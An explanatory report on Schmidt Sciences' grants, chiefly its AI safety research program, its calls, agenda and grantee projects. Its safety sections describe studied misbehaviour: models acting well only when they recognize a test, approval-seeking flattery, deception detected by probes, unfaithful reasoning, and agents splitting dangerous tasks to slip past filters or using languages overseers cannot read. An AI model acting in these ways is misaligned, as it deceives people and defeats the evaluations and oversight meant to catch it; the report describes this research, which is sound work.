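The Climate center announced three large rounds of grants in less than a year: $45 million for the carbon cycle in October 2025, $33 million for freshwater in March 2026 and $26 million for putting climate models to practical use in August 2026. Much of this money pays for measurement. In one freshwater project, researchers and local partners will install cheap sensors for rain, rivers and groundwater in places with little data, including Ghana, Laos and the Andes. The August money goes to five international teams over five years, and Schmidt Sciences (2026) wants them to connect global models with actual power grids, farms and factories. AI plays a larger part in the older climate modeling program that uses FTorch. One of its projects added fast climate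 emulators to En-ROADS, a policy simulator with hundreds of thousands of users in more than 100 countries. A climate emulator is a simplified model, sometimes a neural network, that imitates the results of a full climate model in a fraction of the time. Schmidt Sciences instead gives the general computing definition of an emulator, which is something that makes one computer system act like another.

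The Biosciences center's main commitment is to feedstocks, the raw materials for fuels and chemicals. In July 2024, Schmidt Sciences and the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research awarded $47.3 million to five projects that aim to replace fossil feedstocks with plant matter and waste. Berkeley Lab is working on farm waste, Rutgers and Princeton on nuisance seaweed, and a center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on removing minerals and metals from biomass. These problems are mostly chemical and biological, and AI fits more naturally with another Biosciences theme, biological data and advanced computation.

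Science Systems supports people who change fields. A university may nominate two researchers for the Polymath awards, according to Penn State's *Schmidt Science Polymaths*, and nominees must have received tenure within about the past three years. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences committed up to $20 million to eight polymaths, including the systems biologist Allon Klein. Each can receive $500,000 a year for up to five years to work outside an established specialty. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Schmidt Science Polymaths 2027*, the award is too small to run a whole modern laboratory, and winners should keep applying for other grants. The Schmidt Science Fellows program, run with the Rhodes Trust, supports researchers earlier in their careers. Selected universities nominate people finishing their doctorates, and fellows then take a research placement in a different discipline.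 They also complete a 12-month leadership program that includes three week-long meetings, according to Schmidt Science Fellows. Neither program is specific to AI, though a fellow or polymath might well choose it as the new field.

### The AI awards beside the rest

The table roughly compares the centers using dated sums from Schmidt Sciences' news. It covers the larger awards from October 2025 through October 2026 and the maximum funding for the 2026 AI2050 fellows.

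| Center | Awards announced | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon cycle, $45 million; freshwater, $33 million; models to action, $26 million | $104 million |
| AI and Advanced Computing | AI2050, over $18 million and up to $16 million; humanities, $11 million and $10 million; AI and jobs, over $3 million | about $58 million |
| Science Systems | Polymaths, up to $20 million | up to $20 million |
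| Biosciences | No large award in this period | – |
| Astrophysics and Space | Four observatories, no sum given | unknown |

On these figures, the AI center accounts for about a third of the $182 million and Climate for well over half. But these shares depend heavily on the dates chosen. If the count began on November 1, 2025, it would exclude the carbon-cycle award, and Climate would fall to $59 million, almost the same as AI. The 13 months also include two AI2050 cohorts. The awards differ in length too. The $26 million for climate action covers five years and the $16 million for AI2050 fellows covers three, so both come to a little over $5 million a year.

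The AI total is too low because it omits at least two items: AI safety grants, for which the news list gives no sum in this period, and the postdoctoral fellowships, which belong to a different center. Biosciences looks inactive only because its large award came in 2024. The Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research paid part of that $47.3 million.

The telescopes could change the balance of spending most, because a space telescope larger than Hubble will almost certainly cost more than everything else in the table combined. Feldman counts the launch of the observatory system among Schmidt Sciences' milestones, but the funders named in the January headlines were Eric and Wendy Schmidt themselves, so it is unclear how much of the money will pass through the organization.

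## Funding for AI safety research

Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research mainly through its Science of Trustworthy AI program, which supports technical work at universities and nonprofits. The program gave its first grants to 27 projects in February 2025, and a second call that spring led to 20 more. In 2026 it opened three more calls with larger awards, one in partnership with Google DeepMind.

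### From AI Safety Science to trustworthy AI

The program began as AI Safety Science, led by Michael Belinsky. It aimed to develop practical methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reduce the risk that they would cause harm, make errors or be misused, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The $10 million averages about $370,000 per project. Grantees could also get computing from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models.

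The first projects included studies of why an attack developed on one model often works on another and how to tell whether a model has already seen a test's questions. Another was titled "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", after an engineering term for 99.999 percent. Agents carry out long series of steps, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.999 percent per step, it will succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

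The second call, which opened in March 2025, concerned inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers had found that models did much better on hard problems if they first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences asked researchers to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity this approach had created and explain in 500 words how they would address it. The best applicants could then submit full proposals for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects from this call, so the round cost at most about $10 million.

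Schmidt Sciences later renamed the program Science of Trustworthy AI, and its directory now lists the first grantees under that name. The program has moved closer to the most serious risks. The spring 2025 call excluded alignment theory and research on catastrophic risks unless they involved inference-time compute, but misalignment is the unifying theme of the 2026 research agenda.

The awards have also grown. In the call that closed on May 17, 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for projects of one to three years. A $5 million award would equal half of the entire first round. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger proposals. It warned applicants against proposing a new benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing, and it wanted them to explain what the field would learn if a project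 failed.

| Call | Applications closed | Award size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Science, first round | – | $10 million for 27 projects | – |
| Inference-time compute | April 2025 | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | May 2026 | up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more | 1–3 years |
| Interpretability pilot | May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–3 years |
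| Multi-agent safety (joint) | August 2026 | up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years |

Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on the May applications by summer 2026. But its program page still listed only the 2025 projects on September 20, and the latest AI items on its home page in mid-November included no safety awards. Some winners may already have their money, since public announcements can come late. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, for example, did not report a "2025" award to its co-director until April 2026.

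### What a grant pays for

Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the 10 percent limit on indirect costs to the whole award, so a $1 million award leaves at least $900,000 for research. Universities usually calculate overhead as a percentage of research costs, and on that basis the limit is 11.1 percent. A university that normally charges 50 percent would expect $450,000 in overhead on $900,000 of research, but the award would cover only $100,000, and the university would have to find the other $350,000 elsewhere.

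Schmidt Sciences usually provides the money as a series of one-year gifts, and the later years depend on progress. It prefers gifts because they need only a simple letter and less reporting than a conventional grant. The arrangement also lets it stop paying for a project that is going badly. But a professor with a three-year project may be able to promise a postdoctoral researcher only one year of salary. Schmidt Sciences will provide several years of funding in advance for such posts if a university's rules or local law require it.

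### The three aims of the 2026 agenda

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, starts from the view that building the most capable AI "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Developers add data and computing power and hope that good behavior will emerge. The agenda defines a system's goal as whatever the system reliably steers toward in different situations. This definition avoids having to decide whether a model really wants anything, and it leaves open whether thinking in terms of goals helps predict what a particular model will do.

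The first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment. One question is about proxies, which are simpler targets that happen to match the intended one during training. Suppose developers want a model to be helpful, so they reward it when users approve of its answers. In most training examples, the helpful answer is also the one users like, so the model could learn to pursue either goal and earn nearly the same reward. But if a user has a bad business plan and wants to hear that it is good, a model that learned to seek approval will praise the plan, while one that learned to be helpful will point out its problems. Schmidt Sciences wants to know whether researchers can detect such a proxy inside a model before it causes trouble, and whether different training would preserve the distinction between the proxy and the intended target.

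The second aim is to develop better tests of AI systems and better ways to change them. A good test should measure what it is meant to measure, predict how the model will behave in real use, and remain informative when developers are trying to do well on it. One obstacle is that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. If a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, but does something harmful in 5 percent of the rest, testers will see harm in only 1 percent of cases. The rate in real use will be 5 percent if the model never mistakes real use for a test. Testers can correct for this only if they know how often the model recognized a test, which is hard to measure. One of the 2025 projects investigates such "Hawthorne effects", a term for changes in people's behavior when they know someone is watching.

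The third aim concerns systems whose work people cannot reliably check, and groups of AI systems that interact. One question is when a weaker supervisor, whether a person or a less capable model, can give useful feedback to a stronger system. Researchers can study this with problems whose answers they know. They hide the answers from the supervisor, apply an oversight method, and see how often it leads to the right judgment as the gap in ability widens. It is harder to know whether a method that works on those problems will also work where nobody knows the answer. Schmidt Sciences argues that most of this research has been theoretical and that models are now capable enough for more experiments.

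### What the grantees are studying

Several of the 2025 grantees study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If it does, a person or another program can read the reasoning and catch a bad plan early. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to make these explanations more trustworthy, according to Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. A common test of an explanation is to change one of its steps and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer another way.

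Atlas Wang's group at the University of Texas at Austin is working on removing sensitive knowledge from models. A model may leave private or dangerous information out of its final answer but still write it down while reasoning. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes methods meant to remove such content from both the reasoning and the answer. This work is in some tension with the Stanford project, because if a method only removes the information from the text, the model keeps the knowledge and anyone reading its reasoning loses a warning sign. The method has to remove the knowledge itself, which is harder to do and to prove.

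Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington has a $300,000 award from Schmidt Sciences to study motivated reasoning, in which people argue toward a conclusion they already favor. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), the project aims to find out when, why and how language models do something similar. This matters for oversight because a biased argument can look as careful as an honest one.

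For OpenAgentSafety, one of the first-round projects, Graham Neubig, Maarten Sap and their colleagues built more than 350 tasks in which agents use real tools, such as web browsers and file systems, and some users have harmful intentions. In their 2025 paper, agents behaved unsafely in 51 to 73 percent of the tasks where they had an opportunity to, depending on the model. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are far out of date, so the percentages don't describe current agents. The tasks may be more useful than the scores, since other researchers can run them on new models.

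### Looking for lies inside a model

The interpretability pilot, which closed on May 26, 2026, sought ways to detect and reduce deception in AI models. Schmidt Sciences counts a model as deceptive when its statements or actions contradict what it internally represents as true or best. A false statement alone does not show deception, because the model may be mistaken. Researchers also need evidence of what the model internally represents, which is why they look inside it.

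The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognize a pattern in a model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity while the model gives answers they have labeled honest or deceptive, train the probe to tell the two apart, and test it on new answers. Schmidt Sciences also wanted methods that change the internal activity to make a model more truthful. In both cases, it sought methods that work better than those that don't require access to the model's internals. If a second model can catch just as many lies by reading the conversation, the probe adds little. Schmidt Sciences was also willing to fund studies showing that the simpler methods work better.

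Good results in a laboratory may not be enough for practical use. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be lies. A company could still use the probe to choose answers for closer checking, but not to block them automatically.

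Good examples of AI models lying are also scarce, so Schmidt Sciences held a competition to create some with the research group Cadenza Labs and NDIF, a project that gives researchers access to the internals of large models. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition* offered each selected team $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, with another $15,000 if its dataset met the agreed specifications. The models had to produce the lies themselves rather than follow a script.

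### Safety among many agents

In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined four partners in a funding call of up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time and can miss what happens when agents from different organizations negotiate and trade with each other.

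For example, a company might give each agent a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A group of agents could still complete a dangerous task by dividing it into harmless-looking parts that pass every filter. This could happen even if no single agent had a harmful goal.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four clusters. The first is realistic test environments, such as simulated markets, where agents have tools and memory and interact over long periods. The second is the science of agent networks, including how failures spread and when a group can do things that its members cannot. The third is testing and strengthening the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments. The fourth is oversight and control of populations of agents, including tracing a failure back to its source. Schmidt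 Sciences emphasizes the test environments because the other research depends on them.

The call excludes commercial products, research on the safety of individual agents, and work that mainly makes agents more capable. It also excludes simple game-theory models unless the researchers can show how the results would carry over to realistic agents. Solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent are excluded because no such overseer exists when many organizations deploy their own agents. The call also leaves out research on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, which Schmidt Sciences treats as a separate agenda. That is reasonable for a technical call, but the public's interests on this subject could conflict with those of Google, whose AI laboratory is one of the sponsors.

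Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, winners can receive up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $1 million for larger projects, and the partner funding a project may add its own conditions. The partners planned to announce awards in autumn 2026, but none had appeared among the latest AI items on Schmidt Sciences' home page by mid-November.

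The call is also part of a newer AI Agents program at Schmidt Sciences. A reposted job advertisement for a *Program Scientist, Agents* offered $250,000 to $375,000 a year. In September 2026, Hale Sirin of Schmidt Sciences co-wrote an article about agents that evolve their own languages, which is close to one of the concerns raised in the call. People will find it harder to supervise agents if they cannot understand what the agents tell each other.

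Schmidt Sciences is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Eric Schmidt was an early donor to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Schmidt Sciences did not yet exist, so his donation should not count toward its total.

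### Is safety science underfunded?

When the program began, Belinsky called AI safety science "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". The economic argument for this claim is fairly strong. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but Schmidt Sciences argues that they have less reason to pay for basic work whose benefits are distant or go to everyone, including competitors. The argument is weaker for tools that help a company sell its product.

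In the month Schmidt Sciences made its first awards, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, opened a call for technical safety research with about $40 million available, four times as much. Other foundations have since entered the field. In 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million for a study of whether AI benchmark scores track real ability in a biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. A good researcher now seems to have several places to apply, though these sums are not a total for the field.

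Safety also received a modest share of the Schmidts' own giving at the start. The first round of funding equaled about 3 percent of what their foundation disbursed in 2024, and Schmidt Sciences' carbon-cycle grants were more than four times as large. Even if the research is essential and badly short of money, the program may have started small because too few researchers were ready to use more. Schmidt Sciences does describe academics as underused in the field and wants to build a larger research community.

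The best evidence of whether a lack of money is holding back AI safety research would be the number of good proposals that funders reject because they can't afford them. Schmidt Sciences gave application figures for its AI and jobs program, but its announcement of the first safety grants included none. The 2026 awards could help answer the question. If Schmidt Sciences finds many projects that deserve $5 million, money was probably holding the field back, but if it finds only a few, the field may instead be short of experienced people.

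### Ties to AI companies

The program depends on AI companies in several ways. OpenAI provided model access for the 2025 grants, and by 2026 Schmidt Sciences was offering credits from more than one developer. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, one of the first grantees, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, a partner in the multi-agent call, and Anthropic named him as an investor in its 2021 funding round. He has therefore had a financial interest in an industry whose products his grantees test.

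One concern is that researchers who need a company's models for their next experiment will avoid embarrassing it. Another is that the choice of topics will favor the industry. Schmidt Sciences funds technical fixes and tests but not research that advocates particular laws, and a company can welcome a better test more easily than a rule that would stop it from releasing a model. US law may explain part of this exclusion, because it limits how much lobbying a charity can do and largely bars private foundations from funding it. But the law allows nonpartisan policy analysis, and the 2025 inference-time call excluded all research on regulation and governance.

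The case for cooperation is that researchers cannot learn much about the strongest models without using them. Credits also cost a company little and do not give it control over a project's design. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences does not seek ownership of grantees' inventions or other intellectual property under its usual gift arrangement. Schmidt Sciences' main leverage is its yearly decision on whether to continue funding.

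The choice of grantees is some evidence that the program is not biased toward the industry. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who received a grant in the first round, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim. The same round included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Narayanan is much more skeptical of such warnings, so the program has not required its researchers to agree with the companies or with each other. A harder test would be whether it renews funding for a grantee who finds a serious fault in a model from Google or Anthropic.
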